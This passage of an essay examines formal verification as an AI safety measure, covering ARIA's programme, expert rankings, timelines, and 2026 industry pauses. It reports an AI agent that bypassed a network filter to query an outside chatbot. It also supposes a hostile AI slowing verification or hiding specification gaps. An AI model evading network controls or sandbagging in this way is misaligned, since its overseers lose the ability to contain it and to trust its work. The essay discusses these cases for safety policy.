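The same methods could also strengthen the systems that contain an AI. ARIA wants proofs about the software that runs AI models, for example that nobody can steal a model's parameters or read another customer's data. For *AI Security Priorities* (2026), Gekker, Steratore and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders and experts to rank ways of improving AI security. Formal verification ranked ninth in importance, as a way to prevent specific dangerous actions, such as an AI sending out data without permission. Some of the authors work for companies that could profit from the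 recommendations, and one company's products are closely related to the recommendation on formal verification. Even so, the ranking suggests that these experts considered such proofs useful but not the most urgent task.

Even a perfectly verified box would not solve Bensinger's original problem, because any blueprint the operators take out leaves by a route they have approved.

### Whether there is enough time

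If Bensinger is right that a careful project would have only three months to five years before a less careful one caused a disaster, a developer that waits for proofs may lose the lead that allowed it to be careful.

Some software can now be proved correct quickly enough. DeepMind took four weeks, which would fit within even the shortest of Bensinger's estimates. Kaashoek and Zeldovich needed 102 days for xv6, which would slightly exceed it. Installing verified software everywhere would take much longer. ARIA's programme ends in late 2027, and Ammann expects other people to develop its most important applications after that.

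Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that AI would not greatly help with verification against serious threats until it was superintelligent, if at all, and that this would be too late. He accepted that AI would help prove theorems, but he doubted it would help as much with models of physics and biology, on which experts have already spent millions of hours. He reasoned that an AGI would only match a human expert, so adding many AGIs might not transform the work. Omohundro replied that this help was already arriving.

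The results of 2026 support Omohundro on proofs, but Dickson had largely conceded that point. Dickson's argument about modelling is weaker than it looks, because a thousand AI experts working day and night would put in almost nine million hours a year. But they would still have to wait for experiments, such as a study that follows patients for five years. Dickson is therefore more likely to be right about new viruses and medicines than about machines based on physics that engineers already understand.

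The speed of verification also depends on whether AI cooperates. A hostile AI could work slowly or keep quiet about a gap in a specification. Ammann lists this among the programme's open questions and asks whether people should assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. A developer that is sure its AI is hostile would have less of the AI help that makes verification fast.

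Bensinger's estimate also assumes that somebody will press ahead while careful developers wait. In August 2026 OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, as it explained in *Path to Astra*. In September it announced a wider pause for its most capable models. According to Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), an AI agent had bypassed a network filter and queried an outside chatbot. That month Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for industry-wide coordination in *We Must Pace the Frontier*.

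These events show that a leading developer will sometimes accept a delay, even with rivals close behind. A few weeks is long enough to verify a small component, perhaps a network filter like the one that failed, but not to build a model of the human body. Voluntary pauses also do not bind the less careful projects that worried Bensinger. The Associated Press reported that Donald Trump vowed in late September never to "stifle" AI, so an American law forcing such projects to wait seemed unlikely.

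An international agreement on gatekeepers could have bound AI developers, but ARIA no longer expects one in time. Verified infrastructure doesn't need one, because a water company can install a verified firewall whatever AI developers decide. Each firewall like this may also make it a little harder for a careless project's AI to cause a disaster, which would give everyone else more time.
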